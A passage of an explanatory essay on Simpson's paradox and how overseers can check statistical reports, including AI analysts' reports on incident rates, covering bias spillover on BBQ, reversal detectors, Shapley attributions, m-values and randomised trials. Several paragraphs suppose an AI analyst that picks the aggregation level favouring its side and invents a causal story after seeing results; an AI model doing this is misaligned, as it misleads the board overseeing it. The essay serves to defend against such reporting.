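| Incidents per task, pooled | 3.0% | 1.68% | −44% |
| Incidents per task, standardised | 2.2% | 2.64% | +20% |

The standardised rates use the two versions' combined task mix, 70% low-risk and 30% high-risk. A board with this table would not conclude from the 44% fall that the new version is safer on similar tasks, and the third line shows where the fall came from. The report should also state that the standardised gap of 0.44 points has a standard error of about 0.27, so chance could still explain it.

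The standardised rate makes the same comparison as the rates by risk class, so it is not a neutral way to judge between the other two comparisons. Both class rates rose by 20%, so the standardised rate rises by 20% whatever mix of risk classes the analyst applies. If the new version had declined high-risk tasks, the board would need incidents per request received instead. That rate can't be calculated from a table of completed tasks, so the rule works better if it also requires the number of requests that each version received and declined.

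An analyst can also satisfy the rule with an irrelevant division. A report that divided the incidents by customers' time zone might show the same fall at both levels and leave out risk class. Even when the report includes the right division, the board has to decide which level matters. In Ermark and colleagues' experiment, people who worked alone did no better than chance when shown both levels.

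### A harm that an average hid

A study of bias in language models shows what stratified figures can add. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models, released in 2023 and 2024, to give less biased answers about gender. They then tested whether the training changed the models' answers about other characteristics, an effect they call bias spillover.

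The test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about groups that face stereotypes. Half of the questions do not contain enough information to answer, so the correct choice is "unknown" or something similar. For example, a question may say only that parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, then ask which teacher is good. The other half contain the necessary facts, and the correct choice is a particular person.

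Accuracy over all questions rose for every characteristic in all three models. The table shows accuracy on the questions about physical appearance before and after training.

| Model | Not enough information | Enough information | All appearance questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% → 77.8% | 47.3% → 72.5% | 68.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% → 43.3% | 68.0% → 88.2% | 62.8% → 65.7% |
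| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 75.6% | 77.5% → 80.7% |

After training, all three models did worse on the questions that gave them no basis for choosing anyone. Accuracy does not show whether their wrong answers followed stereotypes, but picking someone in these cases is an unfounded judgement about a person. Someone who read only the last column would think training had helped in every respect.

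Paraschou and colleagues connect this result to Simpson's paradox, but it is not a strict reversal because accuracy rose on the questions with enough information. The average combined that rise with a smaller fall on the other questions. A change in mix did not cause the result, since each kind of question made up almost the same share before and after training. When the mix is the same in both periods, a reversal cannot occur, but the average can still hide harm in one stratum.

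BBQ is split evenly between the two kinds of question by design, and real use may differ. At the accuracies in the table, training would have lowered Llama's overall accuracy if more than about 59% of questions had lacked enough information. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. The share of such questions might exceed these thresholds if a company used such a model to judge people from very short descriptions.

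Before training, Mistral gave no valid answer to 105 of the 1,576 appearance questions, and its published accuracy appears to leave those out. Counting them as wrong would reduce its fall in accuracy from 11 points to about 7.6. Qwen's fall amounts to only 19 of 788 questions. The table of significance tests for Qwen contains a p-value of 1.611, which is impossible, so its other p-values need caution.

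### Stating the question first

A dishonest analyst needs to know which level favours its side before it can choose that level. The board can make this harder by writing down the question the analysis must answer before the work begins. If the board asks whether the new version would cause fewer incidents given the same customer requests, the analyst needs incidents per request, because declining tasks counts as part of the version's effect. If the board asks whether the new version is less likely to cause damage on a task it carries out, the analyst needs the rates by risk class.

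The analyst should also state why it thinks the mix changed, so that outsiders can challenge the explanation if it is wrong. For example, the board can check "high-risk tasks became rarer because a bank left" against customer records. It couldn't do this if the analyst wrote only "we adjusted for risk class", which doesn't give a cause.

Researchers sometimes fix their whole analysis in advance. This prevents them from changing it later, but it can commit them to the wrong strata if they do not yet know which factors matter. Fixing only part of the analysis may achieve little. Miao and colleagues told agents with opposing beliefs about immigration exactly which quantity to estimate, and the agents still diverged. The agents were free to choose the countries, years, control variables and statistical method, including whether to pool countries.

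An overseer may also find it hard to verify that the statement came first. An AI analyst with the full data could compare the versions at both levels within minutes and then write a causal assumption to fit the result. The board could withhold the incident records until it received the statement, but this would only partly solve the problem, because the analyst would still see that the high-risk share had fallen from half to a tenth. If it expected high-risk tasks to cause more incidents, it could work out that pooling would favour the new version. It is therefore safer for someone with no stake in the result to write the question and check the explanation for the mix.

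### Automated warnings

Software can look for a reversal even when nobody suspects one. In 2017 Yue Guo, Carsten Binnig and Tim Kraska published a workshop paper on detecting reversals while a person explores data. In 2018 Babak Salimi and colleagues demonstrated HypDB, a system that does something similar for database queries. According to Yang and colleagues, it uses tests of statistical independence to find queries prone to the paradox and then rewrites them.

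A warning of this kind would have alerted a hospital manager to the kidney-stone reversal if the database had recorded stone size. But the imaginary drug trial has the same counts, so a test based on the counts alone would give the same warning there. A program that always divided the data after a warning would correct the manager's comparison but make the doctor's comparison in the drug trial misleading.

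Teng and Lin's De-paradox Tree chooses subgroups and estimates the effect in each. It measures how similar the treated and untreated people in a subgroup are using a "kernel distance", which compares whole distributions of characteristics, not just their averages.

Teng and Lin compared the algorithm with other tree-based methods on simulated data, using 100 datasets of 2,000 cases for each design. The algorithm produced smaller trees with better-balanced groups, although one competing method estimated the effects more accurately. They also altered real voting records so that two known variables influenced who received a letter urging people to vote, and another two influenced how people responded. The algorithm found all four variables when these influences were medium or strong, while two older methods missed some. These benchmarks tested whether the algorithm could recover patterns the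 researchers had planted, but not whether it would help the non-experts it is meant for make better decisions.

The job-training example is weak evidence of a reversal. The estimated effect, in transformed units of income, was −0.14 overall and between 0.23 and 1.18 in the three subgroups, but all four 95% confidence intervals include zero. Teng and Lin nonetheless conclude that the programme seems to have benefited all three subgroups.

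Another of their examples shows how the tool can mislead someone who does not consider causes. They examined whether students on a Python programming course did better in quizzes if they had studied more code examples. The largest effect was among 59 students with low initial scores who worked through the examples slowly. But the course software recorded speed while students were using the examples, so the number of examples they studied could have affected their speed. Speed may therefore be a mediator or a collider, and users are supposed to exclude such variables before running the algorithm. Teng and Lin suggest that a future version could warn users about this requirement. They also note that a slight change in the data can produce a different tree.

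A check can produce so many warnings that the important one is overlooked. In the four datasets that Yang and colleagues searched, between 20% and 48% of the reversals repeated others, and the diabetes survey still had more than a million distinct ones. An overseer could shorten the list by asking only about the comparison that the decision depends on. But a search for strict reversals would still have missed the harm in the bias-spillover study.

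Some tools try to explain why a pooled rate changed. *Explaining the "Why"* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two data centres. Within a minute, successful requests rose from 40 of 50 to 45 of 50 at the first and from 10 of 20 to 55 of 100 at the second, yet the overall success rate fell from 71.4% to 66.7%. The paper's table lists the first centre's new rate as 95% instead of 90%, but readers can catch the mistake because the paper also gives the counts.

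Zhou and colleagues divide up such a change using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Here the players are the numbers of successes and requests at each centre. The method changes these numbers from their old values to their new ones in every possible order, and averages each number's effect on the overall rate. The resulting contributions always add up to the total change.

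In the example, the basic Shapley formula attributes +5.2 points to the first centre and −10.0 to the second, even though the second centre had improved. The −10.0 is the sum of −57.1 points for the second centre's extra requests and +47.1 for its extra successes. Kitagawa's method divides the same fall into +7.6 points from better rates and −12.4 from the change in mix. Both calculations are correct, but reporting only the Shapley total for each centre could lead a manager to blame the second centre for a fall that came from the change in mix.

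### Comparing a report with the analyses nobody reported

An overseer can also ask whether other defensible analyses of the same data would have given a similar result. Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with an *m-value*, short for "multiverse value". A p-value holds the analysis fixed and considers what would happen with new samples of data. An m-value holds the data fixed and considers what would happen with other analyses. If t is the reported result and T is the result of a defensible analysis chosen at random, then:

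m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

If only 1% of the defensible analyses give a result as high as the reported one, m is 0.02, because the share is doubled to allow for results that are unusual in either direction. If reports were random draws from the defensible analyses, 5% of them would have m-values below 0.05.

Nobody has a complete list of defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with a method called *Agentic Bootstrap*. Agents with opposing beliefs, or with none, analyse the data repeatedly, and every specification that passes an AI review joins the comparison group. For the immigration question, this group was the same 4,392 specifications used to show how each choice affected the results. The set cost about $100, and an overseer could use it to judge any number of reports on the same question.

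Miao and colleagues computed m-values for 897 analyses by 42 teams of human researchers. About 121 of the analyses (13.5%) had m-values below 0.05, compared with about 45 expected from random draws, and 1.8% had m-values below 0.01. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' had m-values below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. One team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, but its m-value was 0.03.

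They consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting, but it could also arise because people and agents prefer different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. The agents' specifications had also passed a review for errors, whereas those teams' analyses needed only a usable test statistic to be included. A low m-value is therefore a reason to question an analyst, but it does not prove selection.

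The result also depends on the agents, their assigned beliefs and their instructions. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the comparison group with GPT-5.4, the original and rebuilt groups agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. If each had flagged 13.5% of the analyses at random, they would have agreed on about 77%. The agreement is reassuring, but models from different companies may have learned the same habits from the same textbooks. The overseer should choose the agents and instructions, because an analyst who chose them could build a comparison group that made its own result look typical.

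The m-value is poorly suited to detecting a convenient choice between two common levels. Suppose that 80% of agents divided the incident data by risk class and reported a 20% rise, while the other 20% pooled it and reported a 44% fall. The m-value of the pooled result would be 0.40, and the result by risk class would not look unusual either. A result gets an m-value below 0.05 only if it is more extreme than all but one in 40 of the analyses.

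A typical analysis can also be wrong. If nearly all the agents divided the data by risk class out of habit, an analyst that found the log of declined requests and correctly counted incidents per request would get a low m-value.

### Independent analysis and random assignment

A second analyst with the original records can try divisions that the first report left out. Someone with the case notes behind the 1986 abstract could have divided the patients by stone size and found the reversal. But if the records covered only completed tasks, a second analyst would not discover that the new software had declined thousands of others. The overseer therefore needs access to the system that produced the data, or at least a description of the cases missing from the data.

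Two AI analysts may make the same mistake, particularly if they run on the same model. Giving them opposite instructions, so that one makes the best case for the old version and the other for the new, can reduce this risk. Together they would probably report both levels of the incident data and competing explanations for the change in mix, which the board could then check against the request log. Both analysts could still be wrong if they relied on the same faulty risk labels.

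The company could avoid much of the dispute about the mix by sending each incoming request to the old or the new version at random, so that both received nearly the same mix of tasks. A bank's departure would then affect both versions equally, and any incidents that the new version prevented by declining tasks would count in its favour. If half the requests were high-risk and neither version declined any, the expected incident rates would be 3.0% and 3.6%. The trial would need about 14,000 requests per version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

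The analyst would have to count every request assigned to each version. If the analyst counted only completed tasks, the new version could still change the mix of tasks by declining high-risk ones, and the results at the two levels could conflict again. The trial would also not measure any damage that other systems caused when customers took declined tasks to them.

Teng and Lin point out that randomised trials are often unethical, impractical or too slow. A company might reasonably refuse to send high-risk work to a version it suspected of causing more damage. For questions such as whether women had a harder time getting into Berkeley in 1973, an overseer has only existing records.
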